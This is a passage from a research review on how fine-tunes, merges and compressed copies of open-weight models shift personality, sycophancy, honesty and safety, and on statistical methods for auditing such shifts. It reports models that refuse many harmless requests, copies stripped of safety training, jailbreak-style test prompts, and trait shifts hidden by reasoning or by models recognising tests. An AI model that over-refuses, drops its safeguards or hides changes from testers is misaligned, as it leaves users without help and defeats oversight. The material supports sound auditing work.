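*Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) applied task arithmetic to personality. The researchers fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B ten times, once for the high end and once for the low end of each Big Five trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), using 10,000 dialogues each time. They subtracted the original weights from those of each fine-tune, then added each difference back at 20 strengths, from α = 0.1 to α = 2.

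The researchers gave each of the 200 resulting models a 44-item personality questionnaire, and a GPT model rated the answers from 1 to 5. The original model scored 4.24 for agreeableness, the agreeable fine-tune 4.69 and the disagreeable one 1.33. By varying the strength, the researchers could set the score anywhere from about 1.1 to 4.9, and strength and score had a correlation above 0.9.

Most of that range is below the original model's score. The model was already so agreeable that merging could raise its score by only about 0.7 points, but could lower it by about 3.1. A hobbyist therefore has little room to make Llama more agreeable, at least as measured on this scale.

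Strengths above 1 produced models more extreme than any the team had trained. At double strength, the disagreeable version generated the line "you're just a pawn in my game." Someone can therefore publish a model with a stronger trait than the fine-tune it came from without training anything. The models followed instructions about equally well at every strength, so a test of that ability would not have revealed the change.

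Control was weaker when the team added five differences at once. The correlation between strength and score fell to an average of 0.58, and to 0.53 for agreeableness. The differences overlapped, probably because all ten fine-tunes had also given the model a similar conversational style. Using DARE raised the correlations to 0.65 and 0.64. Part of the drop may instead come from the narrower range of strengths in these merges, which tends to lower a correlation. The team kept each strength between 0.1 and 0.4 because higher totals damaged instruction-following.

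Describing the five traits to the model with adjectives in a prompt worked better than merging. The average correlation was 0.83, and the correlation for agreeableness was 0.91. Merging therefore isn't the most precise way to give a model a personality. But a prompt is easy to read and remove, whereas a merged personality stays in the weights that the next person downloads.

Subtraction was the least predictable operation. Subtracting the "high agreeableness" difference lowered the score from 4.24 to 2.60. Subtracting the "low agreeableness" difference should have raised the score but lowered it to 3.60, and the same thing happened with all five traits. Sun and colleagues write that these subtractions raised the scores, but their results table shows this is true only in comparison with the models from which they had subtracted the "high" differences. Some of the altered models also answered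 the questionnaire with disclaimers that an AI has no feelings. The differences evidently contained general conversational habits as well as the trait, so subtracting a "warmth" difference from a sycophantic model might remove more than the warmth.

The personality differences also worked on other derivatives of the same model. The team trained a version of Llama to play Beethoven, and merging in the "high extraversion" difference raised its extraversion score from 2.4 to 3.9. When asked whether it was sometimes shy, the unmerged version agreed, while the merged one replied, "I am not shy. I am a master of my craft." Differences trained on English dialogues raised extraversion from 3.15 to 4.44 in a Korean derivative and from 2.25 to 3.75 in a Chinese one, but the "low extraversion" differences barely changed either model's score.

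The Beethoven experiment resembles the companion-app merge, but it gave more weight to the added personality. The team kept 60% of the role-play change and added 140% of the personality change. The second person used 50% of each, so the warmth might be much less obvious in their merge.

These agreeableness scores don't measure sycophancy. They come from a questionnaire about whether someone is helpful, forgiving, trusting or quarrelsome, and Shah and colleagues found that in some models the personas with higher scores agreed with users less.

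*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) compared directions for different traits inside four models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and found that the direction for sycophancy aligned most strongly with the one for extraversion. This result is preliminary, and similar directions don't prove that one trait causes the other. But it suggests that a tester who used agreeableness as a stand-in for sycophancy could be measuring the wrong thing.

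### Honesty and safety after a merge

*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of ordinary merges. The team trained five variants each of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on pairs of better and worse replies. One variant was trained on data about helpfulness, one on honesty, one on harmlessness, and two on combinations of these. The team then merged the five variants in 13 ways.

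"Honesty" in this study means doing well on HaluEval-Wild, a test of whether a model makes things up, which is narrower than candor. The safety scores come from Salad-Bench, a set of harmful requests. Higher scores are better on both tests.

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, original release | 53.5 | 62.2 |
| Honesty, five parents | 53.3 to 56.0 | 50.6 to 65.2 |
| Honesty, 13 merges | 53.0 to 59.3 | 56.1 to 61.8 |
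| Safety, original release | 91.2 | 78.1 |
| Safety, five parents | 89.8 to 92.4 | 74.8 to 85.4 |
| Safety, 13 merges | 88.0 to 92.2 | 80.1 to 84.4 |

The team used the same training data and merging methods for Llama and Mistral, but 12 of the 13 Llama merges were more honest than the original model, while all 13 Mistral merges were less honest. One of the Mistral parent models had gained three points of honesty, and no merge kept any of that gain. A fine-tuner who read only the Llama results would have expected merging to make Mistral more honest.

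Safety scores held up better, staying within about three points of the original in every Llama merge and rising in every Mistral merge. The conditions were favorable, however, because the team had trained some of the parent models specifically to be harmless. Hobbyists who merge a role-play model with an affectionate one usually don't include a parent trained that way.

Some merges also scored outside the range of their parents. Seven of the Llama merges scored higher on honesty than any of the five parents, and three scored lower on safety than any of them. The gaps were mostly small, and some may be noise. Still, the behavior of both parents doesn't set firm limits on how the merge will behave.

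*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) provides evidence that merging can weaken safety. It tested merges of the chat versions of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with their own base models. Some people merge models this way because chat training can make a model overconfident. As the share of base weights grew, scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, fell toward the base models' scores of roughly 43% to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed.

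The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk, because the base model is already public and the merge is at least as safe. That is a reasonable point about what a malicious person could obtain, but it is less reassuring for someone who downloads the merge expecting it to behave like the chat model. Some of Yang and colleagues' merges also fell outside their parents' range, so a merge may score below the base model.

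*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), a study of deliberate attacks, found that merging models that each pass safety tests can produce a model that fails them.

None of these studies measured how often a warm model agrees with false beliefs after merging. The extra errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found in warm models might halve, disappear or grow in the companion-app merge, and only testing it would show which.

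### Audits of public models

Public derivatives are the kind of model people actually download, but they are harder to study than models researchers train themselves, because their makers may not have disclosed the data, the method or even the parent model.

*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) was an early audit of six small chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft, along with two popular community fine-tunes of each from Hugging Face. The original models and the fine-tunes each answered 2,400 prompts, many chosen to provoke abuse, and an automatic classifier counted the toxic replies.

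Toxicity rose in eight of the 12 fine-tunes and fell in four. Some changes were tiny, but one version of Phi-3 went from 3.5% to 10%, and one version of Gemma 2B from 1.1% to 6.7%. The makers' aims did not reliably predict the change. An "uncensored" Llama 2 rose from 6.3% to 10%, while a Gemma 2 whose maker had also tried to remove refusals rose only from 0.6% to 0.8%. Among fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 made for other languages, a Chinese one became more toxic on the harshest prompts and a German one became less toxic. None of the 12 came with published safety results.

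Hawkins and colleagues picked models by monthly downloads, so their sample reflects use better than most. But it dates from September 2024 and includes only two derivatives per model, and we can't infer anything about flattery from toxicity.

The most detailed recent audit is by Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*. They collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters from Hugging Face, based on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters from four families. They narrowed these to 1,298 by searching the model cards for keywords. They then used a language model to check whether each card described the task, the training method, the data and any safety measures, and chose a varied set from the better-documented ones. The main sample had 14 models, including the originals, from two families, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B.

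They tested the models on 15 public benchmarks, grouped into four measures:

- Safety is how often a model avoids complying with harmful requests.
- Cyber is how often it avoids helping with cyberattacks.
- Over-refusal is how often it accepts harmless requests, so a higher score means fewer needless refusals.
- General ability covers knowledge and reasoning.

Each measure runs from 0 to 100. The table gives the difference from Meta's chat version, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, with negative numbers meaning worse.

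| Model | Purpose | Safety | Cyber | Over-refusal | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Meta's base model | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, using content-safety data | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | Writing code | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
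| Abliterated | Removing refusals | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions with reasoning | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Average | | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |

Safety fell by 4.9 points on average, but individual results ranged from a loss of 17.5 to a gain of 6.2. Only one of the eight models, Vikhr-Instruct, improved on the safety measure, while four improved on the cyber measure. Safety fell far more in a model trained on content-safety data than in one whose maker had set out to remove refusals.

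The average also overstates the loss of safety caused by third parties. Its first row is Meta's own base model, which came before the chat version and so is not a fine-tune of it. Without that row, the average loss is about 3.1 points.

Two more rows may not belong in the comparison. Han and Takahashi measured how far each model's weights in one layer had moved from the chat version's. The figure was 18.3% for the base model, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, and 0.9% to 3.8% for the other five. People probably built Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct on the base model. If so, those two never had Meta's chat and safety training, and fine-tuning can't have eroded it. The other five lost an average of about 0.9 points. An auditor who compares a derivative with the wrong parent can therefore overstate how much a trait has shifted.

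In the Qwen derivatives, by contrast, average safety rose by 0.7 points, but the over-refusal score dropped by 20.1, meaning that they refused many more harmless requests. One derivative gained 18.5 points on safety and lost 29.7 on over-refusal. A model that refuses almost everything will score well on safety, which is a good reason to report both scores. In small samples of larger models, average safety rose by 1.4 points in Llama 3.1 8B derivatives and fell by 2.3 in Qwen3.5 27B derivatives.

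Small differences in these scores mean little, because the three language models that judged the replies all agreed on only 22% of them. Some replies that the panel marked as harmful compliance began with a refusal. General ability is a weak measure for the smallest Llama models, because even Meta's chat version scored only 16.9 out of 100.

Han and Takahashi acknowledge that their sample isn't representative of public models. They favored well-documented models, whose makers may be more careful than average. They also deliberately included models trained on harmful data or altered to refuse less, which biases the results in the opposite direction. They collected only fine-tunes and adapters, so the sample has no merges or quantized copies. It can show that public derivatives of the same model differ widely, but not what share became less safe.

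### One patch for a family of models

Han and Takahashi also tested a repair. They gave the original chat model harmful and harmless prompts and recorded how its internal activity differed between the two. This difference gave them a "safety direction" much like the trait directions that Nghiem and colleagues used, and they built a small adapter from it. In the 1-to-2-billion-parameter models, the adapter increases by a fifth what certain weight matrices already contribute in that direction. Anyone can add the adapter to any derivative of the same model, and remove it later, without further training.

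The adapter raised the Llama derivatives' average safety from 50.9 to 59.3, higher than the original chat model's 55.8. Across all four measures, it recovered 2.3 of the 4.2 points that the derivatives had lost. But over-refusal got 2.1 points worse, and three of the eight models did worse overall with the adapter. When the researchers relied on one judge at a time, some of the safety gains in the small models vanished or turned into losses.

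RESTA, an earlier method, uses task arithmetic to add a safety difference to a fine-tuned model. In a comparison with the patch, RESTA raised safety by 5.9 points, gave the same overall improvement and slightly reduced over-refusal. Task arithmetic can therefore restore safety in some merges, although it weakens it in others.

Such a patch is attractive to a company that has downloaded a model and does not know how its maker trained it. It would not have helped the companion app much, because the user with high blood pressure needed a correction rather than a refusal.

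### Copies that outlast the original

A fine-tuner who discovers a problem can delete the model from their own page, but that doesn't delete copies elsewhere. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the security company 10a Labs, has the best figures on this copying. Between January 2024 and March 2026, it found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed safety training, and 8,164 compressed copies of them, or about 2.4 copies per original.

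Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and only 24% of those who produced original models also redistributed models. So the person who uploads a copy is usually not the maker, and the two often have no contact. If the maker takes the original down, copies remain under other accounts, in other file formats and on other platforms such as Ollama, a service for running models on one's own computer.

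One of the three accounts, with 936 copies, had disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models by the time 10a Labs published. Because so few accounts do so much of the copying, a host can remove hundreds of models at once by acting on one account, though it can't remove the copies on people's own machines.

These numbers are for models that many people want because the originals might be removed. An affectionate chatbot from an unknown hobbyist may have no copies, but even one is enough to cause trouble. If the hobbyist learned that the warm version endorsed false medical beliefs and deleted it, the merged model would stay online and the companion app would keep using its own file. The company would not automatically be notified that one of the parent models had been withdrawn, or why.

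### The missing audit of sycophancy

No published audit appears to have measured sycophancy or candor in the fine-tunes and merges that third parties share. Existing audits of public models cover toxicity, refusals, cyberattacks and general ability. So we can only guess how many public "friendly" or "companion" models are more sycophantic than their originals, or by how much.

The closest work is on the developers' own training. Some developers publish checkpoints of a model from several stages, from the base model to the finished chat version. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests such checkpoints from the OLMo 3, Tülu and SmolLM3 families for agreement with users' opinions and for social sycophancy, which means protecting a user's self-image instead of being frank.

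*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found that sycophancy was already present before the later stages of training in most of the model lines it measured, and that those stages could raise or lower it. A derivative model may therefore have inherited its sycophancy from the developer's original release, and the fine-tuner may even have reduced it.

The same study tested whether auditors could use earlier versions of a model to predict the fifth of test questions on which the finished model would give in most to a user's opposing opinion. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the version from the stage just before the final one identified 90% of those questions. A sibling model, trained from the same base by a different route, identified about 50%, and random picking would get 20%.

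If this also holds for third-party fine-tunes, which the study didn't test, an auditor with little time could start with the questions on which the direct parent gives in. The companion-app merge has two direct parents, the hobbyist's warm version and the role-play model, so the auditor would need to test both. That would be possible only if the second person had named them and both were still online.

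## How can a trait shift be measured against the original release?

Suppose a test finds that the merged model in the companion app endorses 40% of users' false claims. That figure alone can't show whether anybody made the model worse. If the lab's original model endorses 20% of the same claims, the people who changed it doubled the rate, but if the original endorses 45%, they slightly reduced it.

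A published score for the original release is an inadequate baseline, because the details of a test can affect the score as much as the choice of model. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how far 18 models' answers lean toward whatever the user seems to believe. Every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on conversational prompts from GPT-5.4-mini than on those from Gemini 3 Flash. By comparison, the leading models' overall scores ranged only from about 0 to 28.

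Changing a prompt's layout can also shift two models' behavior in opposite directions. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) measured how often models gave in when a user objected to their answers on 36 multiple-choice questions. Moving an instruction about the answer's format from the objection to the question raised that rate by 19 points for Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points for Qwen3-4B.

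A tester has to do new runs of both models with the same questions, system prompt, sampling settings, length limit and judge. This is practical with open-weight models if the fine-tuner has named the original. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeTune, a software library that already does this for refusals. SafeTune runs seven benchmarks on a fine-tuned model and its original and reports how far the average refusal rate fell, but it doesn't report sycophancy or candor.

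### Kaplan's instrument

Two runs of the same unchanged model can give different results even under identical conditions, because models choose their words partly at random. Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method for telling a real shift from this noise.

The method starts with a "stem", a question about one tendency, such as whether a model would accept being stopped by its operator. A separate model rewrites each stem in six ways. Kaplan used 30 stems on accepting oversight and 30 on self-interest, which test whether a model declines resources or access that its task doesn't require. Kaplan also used 35 requests for help with something harmful, without paraphrases. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, sorted the replies into categories. For each question, one category counted as "aligned".

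Kaplan then put every question to every model twice to see how much the results varied between rounds. On self-interest, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points even though nothing about the model had changed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero for two of the 40 model versions, which is the number expected by chance. A fine-tuner who sees a 3-point change on a test of this size therefore has little reason to think the model has shifted.

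To check the measurement against known quantities, Kaplan also fine-tuned models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Every version trained on the same questions for the same length of time, so only the harmful share differed.

To find the source of the noise, Kaplan had the classifier score 600 replies a second time, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. In the self-interest comparisons, the classifier accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability, and the models' randomness accounted for most of the rest. A tester with money to spare would therefore do better to spend it on more questions before a more consistent judge.

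The smallest shift that a test will detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 times the test's standard error, the typical size of its random error. With 30 stems, the smallest detectable shift was about 3 points in the best case and 6.5 to 11 points in noisier ones. Halving that threshold takes four times as many stems.

When a test finds no significant shift, Kaplan reports how large a shift the test could have missed. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.2 points lower on self-interest after training on correct medical advice, with a 90% interval from −8.6 to +4.2. A deployer learns much more from "a change of up to 8.6 points is possible" than from "no significant change," though both are true.

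### A shift that reasoning hides

Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which answers directly. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often each model gave the aligned answer on self-interest than a version of it trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
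|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen's traits looked unaffected until 90% of its training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights showed a trait shift that grew steadily as the share of harmful answers rose, although the shift at 25% could be noise. Readings of the model's internal trait directions also shifted steadily. Its medical advice followed the same pattern. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, Qwen gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

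A few sentences of reasoning can hide most of the shift. In a separate run at 75% harmful, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced it from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots seemed to hide some of the shift too, though that result is less certain. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so training on them mainly changed how Qwen answers directly. Another is that reasoning brings back more of the behavior the developer trained into the model. Kaplan's experiments don't establish which is right.

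Companies often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save time and money. A fine-tuner could honestly report that a test with reasoning on found no trait shift, and a deployer could then switch reasoning off and expose users to a very different model. Testers need to report results for both settings.

Kaplan's comparisons also differ from trait shift as defined here. They set a harmful fine-tune against a harmless one, which is the right way to find a cause because it isolates the effect of the harmful answers. Users, however, experience the whole difference from the original release. With reasoning off, the original Qwen gave the aligned answer on self-interest 82.8% of the time, the version trained on correct advice 87.8%, and the fully harmful version 44.8%. The shift is therefore 38 points when measured from the original, compared with 43 when measured from the version trained on correct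 advice.

For refusals, the choice of baseline matters even more. Training on correct advice alone cut refusals of harmful requests by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off and by 19 points in Llama. A tester who compared only the two fine-tunes would miss that loss, so it's best to test the original release as well.

None of these results concern sycophancy or candor. Kaplan included both in a preliminary run on seven dimensions. The test for sycophancy was "position stability," which meant keeping a correct answer when a user pushes back. Two dimensions covered parts of candor. "Calibration and disclosure" meant admitting limits and not inventing references, and "truthfulness under incentive" meant reporting errors and failures. But the run had only about 25 questions per dimension, counting paraphrases, so it could detect only large shifts. Kaplan carried forward the two dimensions with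 the clearest shifts, self-interest and oversight, and added the harmful requests. It is therefore still unknown whether reasoning can hide a rise in sycophancy.

A single average score can hide a large shift in one trait. In the preliminary run, the fully harmful Qwen's average across all seven dimensions moved by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but its self-interest score moved by about 18. When Kaplan wrote new questions on self-interest and tested the model again, the shift was 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when a researcher picks out a result because it was large, so it is a good idea to confirm any surprising shift on new questions.

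### A test that can stop early

Kaplan's method fixes the number of questions in advance. An auditor with a small budget might prefer to stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Stopping this way is risky with an ordinary statistical test, because every extra look at the data is another chance of a false alarm.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, solved this by treating the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money. For each prompt, both models reply, and a scoring program rates each reply from 0 to 1 for some behavior, such as toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the scores so far, bets on how the two new scores will differ. If b is the original's score and b′ the derivative's, the auditor's money W changes to

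W × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

where φ is the network's bet and ε is the tolerance, the amount of difference that the auditor is willing to accept. The auditor declares a shift if W reaches 20. When the true difference is within the tolerance, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, or 5%, however often the auditor checks.

Suppose the bets gain exactly 10% on every prompt, though gains in a real audit would be less regular. With no tolerance, W passes 20 after 32 prompts. With ε = 0.05, it takes 67 prompts because the accepted difference offsets part of each gain. With ε = 0.1, W shrinks and never triggers the alarm.

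Choosing the tolerance, ε, means judging which differences matter. Richter and colleagues based it on differences that people already accept. In one audit, they set it to 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 8B and the same model with different sampling settings. With that tolerance, the test detected increased toxicity in all five versions they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. The most toxic version, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than an "uncensored" Llama they included for reference.

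With the tolerance set to zero, the test also detected Llama versions whose safety training the team had deliberately removed. It detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, using at most 2,000 prompts. When the team compared models with themselves, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

The mathematics doesn't limit the test to toxicity, so an auditor could replace the toxicity grader with one for sycophancy, though Richter and colleagues did not try this. An alarm would show that the two models differ by more than the tolerance, but not which is more sycophantic, so a derivative that had become less sycophantic would also set it off. The test also isn't designed for behavior that appears only in rare situations. If a companion model gives in mainly to sad users, an auditor who sends it mostly cheerful prompts could easily miss the problem.

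In later work, *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) applies betting to continuous monitoring, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) seeks similar guarantees for audits that adapt as they go. Other researchers look for changes that nobody thought to test for. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies from two models and proposes a way the models differ. The researchers then check the proposal on pairs the language model has not seen.

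Someone who checks hundreds of possible differences this way will find some by chance. The side-effects study therefore limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) builds a similar limit into audits in which a model proposes new tests in successive rounds. For example, these methods might reveal that a derivative has started praising users' spelling, which no standard test would cover.

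### Tests that disagree about sycophancy

All of these methods need a way to recognize a sycophantic reply, and researchers don't agree on one. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main approaches, including describing a user's background to see whether the model adopts matching views and asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. None of the studies it reviews had checked whether people would perceive the replies as sycophantic.

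The choice of test can reverse a result. *Don't Blame The Preferences* ran three tests on the same versions of three models:

- SycEval measures how often a model changes its answer to a math or medical question after the user objects. The study counted only changes from a correct answer to a wrong one.
- A set of opinion questions from Perez and colleagues measures how often a model sides with a user who has described their beliefs. A score of 50% is neutral.
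- ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in advice, such as validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance and accepting a doubtful premise.

The table shows the change in each score, in percentage points, between the version trained on example replies and the finished model. Positive numbers mean more sycophancy.

| Model | SycEval | Opinion questions | ELEPHANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | −10.8 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
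| OLMo 3 7B | +7.4 | +13.9 | +2.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | −5.2 | +8.7 | −0.5 |

Tülu 3 became better at sticking to correct answers and more likely to side with users' opinions, while the way it gave advice barely changed. A publisher could describe the model as less sycophantic, more sycophantic or unchanged, depending on which respected test it cited.

Agreement on opinions is the weakest evidence of the three because a model can share someone's view without saying anything false. The same limit applies in Shah and colleagues' persona study.

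*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question with SycoDrift, a test of 3,298 fixed messages from invented users. Each message has a label for whether the user's claim is false, disputed or impossible to verify. A grader flags a reply only if the model fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. Omission is one of the categories, so the test can catch the kind of silence that left the eulogy writer believing in the visible wall. The grader agreed with the majority of human labelers on 275 of 299 replies.

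Botas and colleagues measure something subtler. If a user is sure that a deal will close and the model privately rates its chances as poor, "there is still hope" is a small concession that a yes-or-no grader might ignore. Judges therefore estimate how likely a claim would seem to someone who had written the user's message, v, and to someone who had written the model's reply, c. For each claim, the researchers fit

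log(c / (1 − c)) = a + β × log(v / (1 − v))

The Pander Score is the average β times 100. A model with a score of 20 that gives a claim even odds when the user is neutral would express about 61% confidence in it when the user seems 90% sure. The score depends on the type of request. Claude Fable 5 scored about 0 in conversation but 19 when users gave it a task that took the claim for granted. A tester who only talks with a derivative could miss a shift that appears when people ask it to write something.

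Several other tests cover parts of sycophancy or candor:

- Syco-Bench, which *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes, measures whether a model mirrors the user's position, favors the user's ideas over other people's and accepts delusional statements.
- *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) is a set of ratings for replies where no answer is objectively right. People tend to like one of its components, excitement, but not another, obsequiousness, so a single total could hide the difference.
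- MASK, which *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) uses, first establishes what a model believes and then checks whether it contradicts that belief under pressure to lie. That separates dishonesty from ignorance, but much of the pressure comes from instructions to deceive, which is different from a user's innocent mistake.

SycoDrift is the closest match for the companion app, because the user stated a false belief in passing and needed a correction. ELEPHANT would help test for flattery and softened advice. Ibrahim and colleagues' factual questions, asked with and without a false belief and a remark about feeling sad, would also work well and have already revealed an effect of warmth that standard benchmarks missed. No single test covers all of candor, so a tester also needs questions whose honest answer is "I don't know."

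SycEval needs adjusting before anyone uses it to compare a derivative with its original. Gupta and colleagues found that at its two weakest levels of pressure, objections made before the model answers name a specific alternative answer, while those made afterward do not. Naming an answer made models follow the user 14 to 50 points more often, so in a comparison either every objection should name one or none should.

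The other adjustment is to compare the models on the same questions. SycEval records changes from a wrong answer to a right one as well as harmful changes, from right to wrong. The harmful changes can occur only on questions that a model first answers correctly, so a derivative that has forgotten some facts will be scored on them using a different set of questions from its original. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) therefore also compares models on the questions that all of them get right. Those questions tend to be easier, and models give in less often on them, so a tester should report how many questions were excluded.

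### How many questions it takes

Suppose the original model gives sycophantic answers to 20% of questions and a tester wants to detect a rise to 25%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real rise and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If each model answers its own set of questions, the number needed per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. With 0.20 and 0.25, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,100 independent questions for each model.

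Larger shifts can be detected with far fewer questions. Ibrahim and colleagues found an 11-point increase in errors when users stated a false belief. Detecting a rise that large from the same 20% would take about 240 questions per model. With only 100 questions per model and rates around 25%, a test can reliably detect only shifts of about 17 points or more.

Asking both models the same questions can reduce the number. Some false claims fool almost any model and others fool almost none, and pairing removes that source of variation. Only the questions on which the two models behave differently carry information about the shift. If d is the share of such questions, the formula becomes

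n = 7.84 × (d − 0.05²) / 0.05²

Suppose the derivative becomes sycophantic on 10% of the questions and stops being sycophantic on another 5%. The two models then differ on 15% of the questions (d = 0.15), and the tester needs about 460 questions. If the two models' answers were unrelated, d would be 0.35 and pairing would not reduce the number of questions needed.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared Llama 3.2 3B with its 4-bit copy on 400 prompts designed to get around the model's safety training. The original complied with 45.0% of them and the copy with 34.8%. Only the original complied on 54 prompts, and only the copy did on 13. If compression made no difference, those 67 prompts should split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven would almost never happen by chance.

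A few changed answers prove little. In the same study, Kaya also made 8-bit copies, which should behave almost exactly like the originals. In a test that forced the models to begin by complying, the label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but in both directions, and the overall rates stayed about the same. Testers can use an 8-bit copy as a control, much as Kaplan compared each model with itself.

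Paraphrases don't count as independent questions. If a model knows that nobody can see the Great Wall from the Moon, it will probably do well on all six wordings of that question, so the other five add little new information. In Kaplan's data, the similarity between paraphrases made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large as with independent questions. In that worst case, the 460 paired questions would have to be replaced by 1,380 replies from each model, or 230 distinct questions with six wordings each. Asking the same 10 questions 110 times would produce 1,100 replies but still cover only 10 independent questions.

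Paraphrases are still useful because a result from one wording may depend on that wording. *SyPS* (2026) measures this dependence by comparing labels across several versions of the same situation. A derivative could flatter users as often as its original on average but be less predictable, because whether it flatters or corrects a user depends more on how they phrase the message.

### How a careful comparison can mislead

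Kaplan argues that a judge's mistakes cancel out when the same judge rates both models. They cancel only if the judge makes the same mistakes about both. If the derivative is warmer than the original, its warmth might affect the judge, which could mistake a gentle correction for agreement or a gentle evasion for a correction.

Kaya's results show that a judge's errors don't always cancel. When Qwen2.5-3B had to begin its replies by complying with a harmful request, the judge found that the 4-bit copy went on to give harmful content 6.2 points more often than the original. Blind human labels put the increase at 19.4 points, though with a wide interval of 6 to 33. Kaya labeled every pair of replies on which the judge's verdicts differed, plus a random sample of the pairs on which they matched. Other testers could copy this check without having to label every pair.

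Random grading mistakes can also make a shift look smaller than it is. If a grader mislabels 8% of sycophantic replies and 8% of the others, a true 5-point rise in sycophantic replies will look like a rise of about 4.2 points. When one judge scores two traits, a link between the scores may come from the judge rather than the replies. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that more sycophantic replies from Google's Gemini models also scored worse for truthfulness, but one judge had given both scores in a single step. The study treats the link as a pattern in one evaluator's scores because it had no independent check of the facts.

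Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Two judges gave Kaplan's questions a rating of about 6 out of 7 for resemblance to a test. The shift was no smaller on the most test-like questions than on the others. This result is reassuring about ordinary fine-tuning, but it can't rule out a model that deliberately hides a change.

Most of these tests use one message or a short exchange, while people talk to a companion app for months. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that sycophancy, or inappropriate agreement, increased when the models were given earlier conversation that revealed a user's personality, even if that conversation came from a different user. Long analytical text slightly reduced sycophancy. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of sycophancy by about 7 points. A company whose app remembers its users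 could therefore see more sycophancy than the fine-tuner measured.

A tester can separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the company's prompt and user profiles by running both models twice, once with no system prompt and once with the company's prompt and a typical user profile. If the original also becomes much more sycophantic with the prompt and profile, they explain at least part of the problem. If only the derivative does, the problem comes from combining the fine-tuning with the prompt and profile, and testing either part alone would not have revealed it.

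Compression can change the result again, and the direction is unpredictable. The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with fewer harmful requests than its original, the copy of Qwen2.5-3B complied with more when the start of its answer was forced, and Qwen3-4B showed no significant change. The widely used Q4_K_M, a different 4-bit format, did not shift compliance in either Llama or Qwen2.5. These results cover only refusals, and compression may affect sycophancy differently. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) also found that a compressed model's overall accuracy can stay the same while many of its answers change.

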